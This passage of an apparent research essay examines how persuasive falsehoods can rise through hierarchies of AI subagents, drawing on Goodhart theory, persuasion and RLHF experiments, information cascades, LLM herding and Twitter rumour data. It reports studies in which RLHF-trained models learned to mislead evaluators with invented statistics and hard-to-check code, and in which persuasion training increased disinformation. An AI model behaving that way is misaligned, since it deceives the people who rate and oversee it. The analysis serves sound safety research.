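Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, show why this matters. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and in a delegation tree the measure is persuasiveness. They treat the measure as the sum of what one wants, here accuracy, and an independent error, which in a report might be the appeal of a good story. If both are normally distributed, a very high total usually comes from a fairly high value of each, because an extreme value of either is so unlikely,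 so picking persuasive reports still picks accurate ones. If the error is heavy-tailed and accuracy isn't, a very high total almost always comes from an enormous error and ordinary accuracy. In that case, as selection gets stronger, the winner's average accuracy first rises and then falls back to that of a report chosen at random, which eliminates the gain of 3.2ρ.

The account of the man whose liver failed after eleven days might be such a report. It is far more appealing than most reports, for reasons unrelated to the quality of the evidence.

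*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) later gave formal proofs. It also examined two reward models, which are trained to score other models' answers. The scores that one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to answers from Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normally distributed, which suggests that its errors were light-tailed. This is mildly reassuring about that kind of scorer, but it is weak evidence about a model or a person who reads a long report and decides what to tell the boss.

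The assumption that accuracy and error are independent is probably the argument's weakest part. One reviewer of Thomas and Kwa's essay found it implausible, because a measure may work well on ordinary proposals and fail completely on one that contains clever manipulation. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption. When the true value and the error are normally distributed, selection still raises the true value, provided that it varies more than the error does. But the paper also gives a heavy-tailed example in which large errors tend to accompany low true values, and there, stronger selection drives the true value to its minimum. Choosing the most persuasive report would then be worse than choosing at random. Hidden caveats might create such a link, because omitting them adds the most persuasiveness to the reports with the most serious problems.

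### Hierarchies and polyarchies

The best-known result in the economics of layered judgment seems to point the other way. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of deciding which projects to accept when everyone sometimes makes mistakes. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a polyarchy, several units decide separately, and a project goes ahead if any one of them approves it.

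Suppose each person approves 80% of good projects and 25% of bad ones, and their mistakes are independent. A hierarchy of five accepts only 0.1% of bad projects but also only 33% of good ones. A polyarchy of five accepts nearly every good project and 76% of bad ones. On these figures, extra layers in a hierarchy filter out falsehood very well but also reject many good projects.

Each level of the hierarchy multiplies the odds that a surviving project is bad by 0.25/0.8, or about 0.31, which is the same calculation as in the delegation tree with a *w* of 0.31. Sah and Stiglitz's managers are right more often than not about every project, so bad projects make up a smaller share of the survivors as depth increases. If managers approved some kind of bad project more readily than good ones, a hierarchy would concentrate it too.

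Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, prove that a hierarchy accepts more bad projects as its members' errors become more correlated. If the errors are perfectly correlated, all five levels approve the same 25% of bad projects, so four of the levels filter out no additional ones. Li and Hai also found substantial correlations between the errors of different language models.

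### What the model leaves out

- Parents usually merge reports instead of choosing one. If the hospital committee kept everything, and each of the nine leaf reports had a 1% chance of being a persuasive falsehood, the chair would receive at least one about 9% of the time. In the selection model with *w* = 2, the chance that her single report is false is about 2%. But in a merged report she would see the falsehood next to eight other findings, some of which might contradict it.
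- Messages change on the way up, and rewording can make a falsehood more or less persuasive.
- *w* is the same at every layer. In the version with very many branches, the odds grow by the product of the layers' separate values, so five layers at 2 and five at 0.5 cancel out exactly. One very careful layer can also make up for several careless ones: a layer at which parents are ten times likelier to pass on a given sound report than a given falsehood undoes a little over three layers at *w* = 2.
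- Leaves make their mistakes independently. If they had all read the same wrong web page, every report would contain the same falsehood, and the parents would have no sound report to choose.

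## Why a false answer can win a single choice

Falsehoods become more common on the way up a delegation tree only if some of them have a persuasive advantage, *w*, above 1. Researchers have measured something close to *w* in experiments on persuasion and on the training of chatbots. In all of these experiments, a person or a model judges each message once and the winning message never goes to a second judge, so the results show what can happen at one node but don't test the effect of depth.

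### Approval without correctness

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the developers adjust the original model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. Answers can score higher by being right more often, but also by being more convincing when they are wrong.

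Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for the second effect in two small models. One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge whether each answer was right. They could consult the passage, but it was about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long, too much to read in that time. The other model wrote programs. Ten engineering and computing students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and neither knew whether an output came from before or after RLHF training.

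After training, the evaluators accepted far more wrong outputs. In the question-answering task, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. In the programming task, the share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 30% to 48%. The outputs were hardly more correct than before. In the programming task, approval rose by 14.3 percentage points and the evaluators' error rate by 14.4. If correctness stayed the same, practically all the extra approval must have gone to wrong programs.

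The question-answering model learned to argue better for wrong answers. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied on a few simple tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them.

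Nobody had told either model to mislead. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the outputs became more accurate and the remaining mistakes fooled evaluators much less often, which suggests that rewarding approval had caused the problem. The evidence is weaker for programming, where there were only ten evaluators and the reward approximated human ratings by checking whether a program passed the two simplest tests. Both models were small even by the standards of 2024.

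A parent in a delegation tree chooses between reports by comparing them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, using similar comparisons between messages. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. They wrote two versions of each, and twenty simulated readers chose between them. El and Zou trained the model to imitate the version that most readers chose. In a variant, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments. GPT-4o then checked the messages for falsehoods.

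With this variant, Llama's sales pitches beat those of its untrained version 56% of the time, and the share that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. Its campaign statements won 55% of the time, and disinformation in them rose from 5.1% to 6.4%. Qwen's social media posts won about 58% of the time, and disinformation in them rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. But disinformation in Llama's posts fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, although these posts also won more often than before. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, in 520 of 925 comparisons.

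Since false messages were rare, most winners must have won for other reasons. The simpler version of the training allows a rough estimate of *w*, because it resembles one layer of the selection model with two reports per parent. If training only reproduced the mix of winning messages, Llama's results would imply a *w* of about 1.8 for election disinformation, 1.1 for misrepresentation in sales and 0.7 for disinformation on social media. But Qwen's social media disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.0% in this version, and a choice between two messages can at most double the rate. The model probably also learned to exaggerate, which may have skewed the other estimates too.

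El and Zou checked GPT-4o's verdicts by hand on only twenty examples for each kind of problem, a small sample when the rates are 1% to 8%. When they repeated the experiment with simulated readers defined by age, sex, education and income instead of a biography, misrepresentation in sales rose again, but election disinformation didn't rise on average.

### Detail persuades, whether or not it is true

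Readers seem to respond to the facts and evidence a message appears to offer, rather than to falsehood itself. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a set position using one of eight strategies. The most effective strategy, offering many facts and much evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Some strategies from the psychology of persuasion, such as recasting the issue in moral terms, did worse than the plain instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

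The most persuasive strategy also made models less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o used it, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies. In another test, a reward model picked the most persuasive of at least twelve candidate replies at each turn. With open-weight models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. This test is the part of the study most like a parent's choice, because the reward model selects a message purely for its expected effect on the reader.

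The false claims were probably a by-product of making more claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, the number of false claims didn't predict persuasion once the total number of claims was taken into account. It seems that more claims persuaded people more, and that models trying to say more got more of it wrong. In the most persuasive conditions, models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, six or seven of them inaccurate. The average was between five and six claims, about one of them inaccurate.

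The study was about political opinions, which mostly have no correct answer, so it can't give a *w* for false conclusions. But it suggests how honest reports might go wrong. If a section reader prefers the paragraph with the most specifics, she will tend to choose the one with the most wrong specifics too, even if she has no preference for errors.

Accurate detail is also very persuasive, even against firmly held beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found in 2024 that talking to an AI model substantially reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Their 2026 paper, *Just the Facts*, reports two experiments with 2,193 Americans that removed possible causes of the effect one at a time. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. A conversation in which the model gave counter-evidence lowered average confidence by 10.9 points.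 The effect was about as large when the researchers told participants that the model would try to persuade them, presented the exchange as a debate or halved the length of the model's replies. When the model had to persuade without facts or reasoning, confidence fell by only 3.8 points.

Conversation wasn't essential either. In the second experiment, a full dialogue lowered belief by 14.6 points, a single tailored message by 11.8, and a chat about an unrelated topic by 1.4. The single message is the most like a report in a delegation tree, because the report's reader usually can't question its author at length.

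Invented detail can persuade people about as well as real detail. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had a model argue either for or against it. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. The difference between the two effects could easily be chance. Participants rated the arguments for the theory as stronger. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Danry and colleagues that deliberately misleading explanations can persuade people more than accurate ones.

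Truth did better when the model could use only accurate claims. Arguments against the theories then moved belief by 11.0 points, compared with 4.6 for arguments in favor. Part of the gap arose because the model sometimes set out to defend a theory but ended up arguing against it after assembling the facts. When it did defend the theory, it arranged true facts to suggest a false conclusion and kept 64% of the ordinary model's effect. The doctor's account of the man of 44 works the same way, though the doctor meant no harm. The man's age, his good health and the eleven days are all accurate, so a reader who checked each detail would find nothing wrong.

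People were also less willing to pass on falsehoods than to believe them. In the last experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. The share who would post in favour of a theory fell by 24 points after they heard the case against it. It rose by at most nine points, depending on the model, after they heard the case for it, and even this could have been chance. A parent decides what to pass on, so this result counts against a high *w*. It may not carry over fully, because people who post in public risk their reputations in a way that a subagent writing to its parent doesn't.

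### What the reader already knows

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of true and false answers. In four experiments, participants answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then got advice on five of them. The adviser was usually a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong.

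Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations in which the model disagreed with the participant and its past record gave no clue to whether it was right. The model won people over 81% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 71% when it argued for the wrong one. Dividing the second rate by the first gives a rough *w* of 0.88, so right answers had a small advantage on average. The advantage was much larger among people who had been more confident beforehand. It was about one point (*w* practically 1) for those who were 50% confident in their original answer and 17 points (*w* about 0.8) for those who were 90% confident. The difference arose mainly because people whose original answer was right were much harder to talk out of it when they were confident.

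This is a problem for delegation trees, because people tend to delegate the questions they can't answer themselves. The chair of the hospital committee asks about liver damage because she doesn't know the answer, so she reads the reports in the same position in which truth had almost no advantage.

True answers did much better in an experiment where the advisers were other participants. Advisers succeeded 65% of the time when arguing for a right answer and 33% when arguing for a wrong one, so *w* was about 0.5. But many of them were arguing for answers they had themselves rejected. When advisers argued for an answer they had given earlier, they succeeded 56% of the time if it was right and 43% if it was wrong, so *w* was nearly 0.8. The samples are small, and a question that fooled the adviser may well have fooled the listener too. Still, these sincere advisers are the relevant case for an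 honest tree, where the leaf who blames the drug for the man's liver failure believes it.

A few falsehoods may have a *w* above 1 despite these averages. The questions differed greatly in how easy it was to defend a wrong answer. In one, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day, and the model had to argue that it would reach half its tenth-day size on day five instead of day nine. The model gave up in 54% of these conversations. On 11 of the 30 questions, it never gave up.

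### Language models as judges

In an AI research system, the parent is also a model, and its preferences may differ from a person's. In *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), models chose between human-written and model-written texts about products and scientific papers, and mostly favoured the text by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. A reanalysis, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), found no detectable extra preference for a model's own writing over other models' writing. Building a tree from several developers' models might therefore do little to remove the bias.

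This is a preference for a kind of writing and may have nothing to do with truth. It also has little effect in a tree where models write every report, but it could matter if a subagent's fluent summary competes with a quotation from a person, such as the registry author's own cautious wording.

Asking a model what convinces it is an unreliable way to find out. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) describes a test that gives a model a controversial question and two paragraphs, one supporting "yes" and the other "no". The researchers recorded which paragraph the model's answer followed, and ran each pair in both orders because order can affect the choice. They also asked models whether a paragraph was convincing, and the replies correlated little with the choices. To learn a parent agent's *w*, an operator would have to observe what the agent passes on.

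Models also seem poor at discounting weak evidence. In *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), their confidence didn't reflect how unreliable the evidence was, and incomplete evidence made them slightly more confident. A parent agent might similarly become surer that the drug is to blame after reading an account that doesn't mention a hepatitis test.

Newer models may be harder to persuade. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models, and models that reason before answering, were harder to persuade. Such models would lower *w* only if they resisted false reports more than true ones.

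### When falsehood has the advantage

The same falsehood can have a *w* above 1 for a hurried reader and below 1 for a reader who can look things up. Lack of time probably makes false answers more likely to win, although none of these experiments varied the time limit. With an hour instead of three minutes, Wen and colleagues' evaluators could have read the whole passage and would presumably have caught more invented quotations. But giving more time to the people whose ratings train the model may not be enough. One of the two question-answering reward models was trained on judgments made without a time limit, and training against it increased the acceptance of wrong answers as much as training against the one based on casual chatbot users' preferences.

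Readers are also vulnerable when they have no source except the report. After the first conspiracy experiment by Costello and colleagues, participants had a second conversation that rebutted the false claims they had heard. Belief fell by 19 points, to about six points below its starting level. Debate between models is meant to supply such rebuttals routinely. It also helps if readers learn the right answer afterwards. In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, a model that had been wrong four times in a row talked 48% of participants out of a correct answer they had been confident about. When participants had learned the right answer after each earlier conversation, it succeeded with only 21%. Parents in a delegation tree seldom find out whether earlier reports were true.

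If developers reward subagents in training when the parent accepts their work, the subagents' reports change, and *w* can rise even though the parent reads as carefully as before.

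## Information cascades in theory and in the laboratory

False answers can also spread without any persuasive advantage. In an information cascade, people copy earlier choices instead of using their own evidence, which can be rational for each of them. An early mistake may then persist no matter how many people come after it.

Economists published two models of information cascades in 1992. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes people who decide in turn whether to adopt something, each seeing what earlier people chose but not why. In Abhijit Banerjee's model, people choose among many options, only one of which pays off, and he calls the result "herding". According to *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), "herding" in his model means essentially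 the same as "cascade".

### Why it can be rational to ignore one's own ball

The model can be illustrated with two urns. One contains two red balls and one blue, and the other contains two blue and one red. A coin toss decides which urn is used. People take turns drawing a ball, looking at it privately, putting it back and announcing "red" or "blue" as their guess about the urn's majority colour. A correct guess earns money. Everyone hears the guesses but sees only their own ball. A drawn ball matches the majority colour two times in three.

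1. Ada draws a red ball. She has nothing else to go on, so she says "red", and everyone can infer what she drew.
2. Ben says "red" if he draws red. If he draws blue, his ball and Ada's cancel out, and he tosses a coin. Suppose he says "red".
3. Cleo draws blue. If the urn is mostly red, the chance of Ada drawing red, Ben saying "red" and Cleo drawing blue is 2/3 × 5/6 × 1/3, or 10/54. If it is mostly blue, the chance is 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or 8/54. The odds are 5 to 4 in favour of red, so Cleo should say "red" despite her blue ball.
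4. Dan knows that Cleo would have said "red" whatever she drew, so he learns nothing from her. He is in the same position as she was and also says "red", as does everyone after him.

If Ada and Ben disagree, their balls cancel out and Cleo is in the position Ada was in at the start. After the first two guesses, there is a 5/9 chance of a cascade on the right colour, a 2/9 chance of one on the wrong colour and a 2/9 chance of no cascade yet. Every further pair faces the same chances. The probability that there is still no cascade after ten people is (2/9)^5, about one in 1,800. Wrong cascades and right ones occur in the ratio 2 to 5, so the group eventually settles on the wrong colour 2/7 of the time, or about 29%. For balls that are right with probability *p*, the general formula is

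(1 − *p*)(2 − *p*) / 2(1 − *p* + *p*²).

If people in Ben's position always broke the tie by going with their own ball instead of tossing a coin, the cascade would be wrong only 20% of the time.

Someone guessing alone would be right 67% of the time, and hearing a thousand earlier guesses would raise that only to 71%. If 101 people showed one another the balls they drew and went with the majority, they would be right more than 99.9% of the time. Hearing the guesses helps so little because, after the first few people, they no longer reveal what each person drew.

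### How a little public evidence breaks a cascade

Once Ada and Ben have both said "red", the odds in favour of red are 5 to 2. They remain 5 to 2 however many people guess after them, because the later guesses carry no information.

If the organiser now draws a ball in front of everyone and it is blue, the odds fall to 5 to 4. The next person to draw a blue ball privately will see odds of 8 to 5 in favour of blue and say "blue", while someone who draws red will still say "red". Guesses reveal people's balls again, so the cascade has broken. Public evidence weaker than a single ball can also break it. With these urns, a clue that is right just over 56% of the time is enough. As Bikhchandani and colleagues put it, the evidence only has to offset what one early person's choice conveyed, even if millions have since imitated it.

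A broken cascade can give way to another wrong one, but occasional public evidence makes this much less likely. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that if private signals are right 75% of the time and there is no public evidence, the thousandth person is in a correct cascade with probability 0.81. This rises to 0.86 with an average of one public signal per thousand people, and to 0.98 with ten.

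Very noisy public evidence can do harm if it arrives before anyone has chosen, because it may barely inform people while making their choices less revealing to those who choose later. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that sketchy early reports about the benefits of oat bran may have been worse than no reports. A chair who mentions a hunch in her brief to the hospital committee could have a similar effect.

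### Do people behave like this?

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the ball game in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). Students in groups of six drew privately from one of two urns with a two-to-one mix of colours and guessed in turn which urn it was, earning two dollars for a correct guess. In the sessions with these urns, cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the early guesses made one possible. Hung and Plott replicated the experiment in *Information Cascades* (2001) and also observed substantial cascades.

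The theory predicts that people will copy others in such rounds, but people might copy for other reasons, and many don't copy when they should. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, tested experimentally whether participants were weighing the probabilities. The rule "follow your own signal" explained their data much better than the assumption that participants did so.

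Weizsäcker (2010) pooled 13 information cascade experiments in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*. A rational player would go against her own signal as soon as it was more likely wrong than right, but the average player did so only when the odds against her signal were above 2 to 1.

That figure is probably too high. Weizsäcker estimated the accuracy of the signals from the draws that participants happened to get, rather than using the true accuracy, which the experimenters had set and announced. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, used the true values on a largely overlapping set of 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people and found that the average player switched at odds of about 1.6 to 1. When it paid to follow others, participants did so 60% of the time, compared with 44% in Weizsäcker's analysis, and they earned 87% of what the best choice would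 have brought them. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also cite a single experiment with almost 20,000 observations in which the bias nearly disappeared.

Cleo's odds were only 5 to 4, so on either estimate the average participant in her place would have said "blue". That would have been a slight mistake for her but useful to Dan, who would have learned what she drew. If everyone guessed the colour of their own ball until one colour was ahead by three guesses, the chance of ending in a wrong cascade would fall from 29% to about 11%. Real cascades should therefore be rarer than the theory predicts, and more fragile, because people with contrary evidence sometimes act on it and so reveal it to others.

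Copying too little can also lead to worse decisions. In the network experiments in *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks* (Agranov, Gillen and Persitz, 2026), participants imitated better-informed neighbours too little. *Learning Through Imitation*, by Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, reports an experiment in which people received the same data and some also saw what others had chosen. The choices added no information, but people who saw them picked the best option more often.

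### Cascades among language models

Language models may be more prone to herding. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted the Music Lab experiment, in which people chose songs to download from a list, sometimes seeing how often others had downloaded each one. The adaptation used 13 models and 168,480 agents. Each agent chose four of 48 newly generated songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents had no information about the others. The rest saw a running count of earlier recommendations, and half of these also saw the most recommended songs listed first.

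Seeing the counts shifted agents' recommendations away from what agents of the same model chose independently. When agents saw only the counts, the average shift was about nine times as large as among people, by a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. When the list was also sorted by popularity, it was four times as large. For all 13 models, the first 30 agents' choices from the sorted list predicted a song's later popularity better than its independent appeal did. The models' cascades were also less self-correcting than people's.

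Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level. Herding also declined as models' general capability rose, so the strongest current models may herd less than the average model. The comparison with people is rough because the people listened to a different set of songs, while the models only read lyrics. There is also no correct answer to which song is best, so the experiment measures copying but not error.

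### One observation counted many times

A cascade can start only if people see earlier answers. Subagents that work in parallel don't see one another's answers, which protects a delegation tree from cascades. Suppose each of the hospital committee's nine junior readers independently answers yes or no and is right two times in three. If the chair sees all nine answers and goes with the majority, she will be right 86% of the time. If each section reader reports only the majority view of her three readers, the chair will be right 83% of the time. If nine people instead guessed in turn, each seeing the earlier guesses, the last would be right only 71% of the time.

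The protection disappears if a parent sends out subagents one after another and tells each what the others concluded. If the most accurate agent answers first, it is rational for all the others to copy it, so the parent never learns what evidence they had. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that it might be better for the least accurate agent to answer first.

Even when the junior readers work in parallel, their answers are independent only if their evidence is. Suppose one reads the doctor's account of the man of 44, another reads a newspaper story about him and a third reads a safety bulletin that mentions the case. All three report that the drug caused a healthy man's liver to fail. Their section reader sees the conclusions but not the evidence, and may think that three men fell ill. If each report were right two times in three and their errors were independent, the three together would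 make the odds 8 to 1 that the drug was to blame. But they all describe one observation, so the odds should be only 2 to 1.

*An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning* (2019) had groups of 40 guess in turn, with each person seeing only some of the earlier guesses. Later participants did substantially better when they saw fewer guesses. One likely reason is that participants treated the guesses they saw as separate evidence, even though many were based on the guesses of the same few people.

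Reports that share a source can still add something. The journalist might have phoned the hospital. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculate what three agreeing reports from one source are worth when each report is right 65% of the time. The answer depends on how strongly the reports' errors correlate:

| Correlation between reports | Equivalent number of independent reports |
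|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 1.0 |

If measurement errors are normally distributed and each pair has correlation ρ, *k* reports carry as much information as *k*/[1 + (*k* − 1)ρ] independent reports. With a correlation of 0.5, ten reports carry as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and adding more reports never raises that number above two.

Shao and colleagues then tested whether it helps to tell a model to count each source only once. They showed models six reports from two sources and compared the models' probabilities with the exact answer. When reports from the same source had independent errors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly, which made their answers worse because they discarded real evidence. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5's answers worse when errors were independent and improved them by about as much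 when the reports were copies. A parent therefore needs to know how the reports are related, which she can't tell from their conclusions.

The problem is more serious when the same model does all the work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent that writes ten research papers, each with evidence that its successor isn't secretly pursuing aims of its own. A reader who treats the papers as independent will be very confident, but the papers may share assumptions and methods, so one flaw could undermine all ten. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) includes a simulation in which a method that assumes independence rapidly becomes less reliable as more reports come from one piece of evidence. The simulation has this dependence built in, so it illustrates the size of the problem but isn't evidence about real agents.

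### Cascades and selection for persuasiveness

In the ball game, people settle on the wrong colour when the early draws happen to favour it. They don't choose between messages, and a guess of "red" is no more convincing than a guess of "blue". A cascade therefore shows how an error can survive widespread agreement, but it isn't evidence that delegation trees select for persuasiveness.

In the ball game, the error rate falls from 33% to 29% and stays there no matter how many people join. But in the selection model, the share of persuasive falsehoods keeps rising with each layer if the persuasive advantage *w* is above 1.

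An investigator could tell a cascade from the selection of a persuasive falsehood by running the same question many times with fresh leaves. Cascades would settle on different answers in different runs, much as Hashemi and colleagues found that separate populations of the same model favoured different songs. A persuasive falsehood should win in every run where some leaf writes it. The two should also respond differently to contrary evidence, since a small amount breaks a cascade but may do little against a story that parents prefer for its vividness.

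Both can happen in the same tree. If the section reader consults her junior readers one at a time and tells each what the earlier ones concluded, the story of the 44-year-old man only has to convince the first two. The rest may then blame the drug even if they found the story unconvincing or never read it.

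## Rumour studies: online sharing and wartime rumours

Rumours pass through many people, unlike the messages in the persuasion experiments, and social media platforms record the route each rumour takes. On Twitter (now X), a retweet repeats the original post word for word. This rules out drift, so a story's spread depends largely on what people choose to share.

### True and false stories on Twitter

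Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, started from stories that six fact-checking organisations had rated true, false or mixed. The organisations' verdicts agreed 95% to 98% of the time. The researchers searched Twitter for replies that linked to one of the organisations' websites, found the tweet each reply answered, and collected all its retweets. This gave them about 126,000 retweet cascades from 2006 to 2017, involving about three million people. A retweet cascade is an original tweet with all its retweets. Unlike an information cascade, it need not involve rational copying. According to Science News, the cascades covered only about 2,400 stories.

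False stories travelled further by every measure. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. No true story spread more than ten hops from its original tweet, but a few false ones went beyond 19. True stories took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people and 20 times as long to spread ten hops.

The people who spread false stories had fewer followers and were less active than those who spread true ones, so their influence can't explain the difference. Automated accounts can't explain it either, since they sped up true and false stories about equally. After adjusting for differences between the accounts that posted the original tweets, Vosoughi and colleagues estimated that people were 70% more likely to retweet a false story than a true one.

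That corresponds to a persuasive advantage *w* of roughly 1.7. In the worked model with three reports per parent, that advantage would raise the share of falsehoods from 1% to 3.5% after four layers and 21% after ten.

Novelty may be part of the reason. Vosoughi and colleagues compared the rumours that about 5,000 users retweeted with the tweets those users had seen in the previous 60 days. False rumours differed more from the earlier tweets than true ones did. Replies to false rumours also expressed more surprise and disgust, while replies to true ones expressed more sadness, anticipation, joy and trust. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't prove novelty made people share. But in the hospital example, the story of the 44-year-old man is more novel than the registry finding that nothing unusual happened.

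### Which claims survive

False stories travel deeper mostly because they are more popular, so this finding may bear less directly on delegation trees than it seems to. Cascades with more retweets tend to be deeper and broader, whatever the story. Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, therefore compared true and false cascades of equal size from the same data, and the differences in shape almost entirely disappeared. According to Stanford News' *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread* (2021), a true and a false story that had each reached 100 people could not be told apart by their pattern of retweets. Cascades of videos, images, news and petitions still differed in shape after the same matching, which shows that the method can detect real differences.

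The remaining finding is that people pass on false stories at a higher rate, and this alone can produce large differences in reach and depth. Suppose each person who shares a true story prompts 0.5 further shares on average, and each person who shares a false one prompts 0.85, which is 70% more. The true story then gets two sharers on average, including the first, and the false one gets 6.7. At the tenth hop, the false story has about 200 times as many sharers (1.7^10). Advantages compound in the same way in the selection model. The higher sharing rate probably also explains the difference in speed, since a story that people share more readily will reach 1,500 people sooner.

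The evidence for the higher rate covers only disputed stories. Fact-checkers investigate claims that somebody doubts, so the sample leaves out most ordinary true news. Vosoughi and colleagues repeated the analysis on 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking organisation had investigated, and the results were nearly identical to those from the first sample. Three students judged the stories independently and agreed on 90% of the cascades. But the researchers had found these stories with a rumour-detection algorithm, so this sample didn't represent ordinary news either.

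They also measured the size of each cascade, not the total audience for a story. True stories were more likely to start more than 1,000 separate cascades, so a true story could reach many people without any single cascade growing large. The equivalent in a delegation tree is a finding that many leaves report independently.

The advantage may also be particular to Twitter. *Rumor Cascades* (Friggeri, Adamic and colleagues, 2014) tracked thousands of Facebook rumours covered by the fact-checking site Snopes. True rumours got more shares each than false ones and spread to about the same depth. Vosoughi and colleagues reply that this sample was smaller and missed the rise of false news after 2013. According to *Engagement with fact-checked posts on Reddit* (2023), Twitter's pattern may have less to do with human nature than with the platform's design, users and weak community norms. A *w* of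 1.7 is therefore a poor guess for readers in general.

### Sharing without being asked

Twitter users aren't answering a question when they share a story, so it can spread because it is funny or shocking. A section reader on the hospital committee has to tell the chair something about the drug, which probably makes *w* lower in a delegation tree than on Twitter. Ugander cites work by psychologists in which encouraging people to consider accuracy before sharing reduced the spread of false news but not of true news. A section reader is presumably already thinking about accuracy.

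People also share things they don't believe. Tamotsu Shibutani's encyclopedia entry *Rumor* describes bored groups whose members pass on reports for entertainment. *When Truth Does Not Take on Its Shoes* (Liu, 2025) mathematically models private chat groups whose members dislike contradicting their friends. In the model, members forward a message if they expect it to bring the recipients' general outlook closer to their own. With enough peer pressure and polarisation, a message can spread widely even if most people doubt it. Neither motive should matter much among copies of one person who want the same thing.

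An honest parent might still forward a claim she doubts. According to *Rumor, trust and civil society*, people who tell a rumour present themselves as reporting it without vouching for it. The section reader for patients might similarly write "one doctor blames the drug for a case of liver failure" because she thinks the chair should know, though she isn't convinced. The chair might then shorten this to "the drug has caused liver failure", turning a claim she never endorsed into a finding.

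### Variants of copied Facebook posts

Between 2009 and 2011, Facebook had no share button for status updates, so users copied a friend's text by hand and often changed it, which a retweet doesn't allow. Adamic and colleagues traced 4,087 such texts through more than 460 million posts.

One of them began "No one should die because they cannot afford health care", and about 11% of copies introduced a change. At that rate, a text has a 56% chance of being unchanged after five hops and a 31% chance after ten.

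Most changes seem to have made no difference to how well a text spread. The Yule process, a model without selection, fits most of the data. In it, every post has the same chance of attracting the next copy, and each copy has a fixed chance of containing a change. Early variants get a head start, so a few become extremely common by luck. If changes are rare, about one variant in 1,000 ends up with 1,000 or more copies. A false claim that dominates the reports in a delegation tree might also have spread by luck.

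Selection did favour some phrases. Variants with a taunt such as "95% of you won't copy this" averaged 11 copies, compared with seven overall. In 102 of the 144 texts with this kind of taunt, the person who introduced it, or one of their friends, had already used it in another text. The taunt pushes people to forward a text whatever its subject, much like Wentworth's urgent message to the root.

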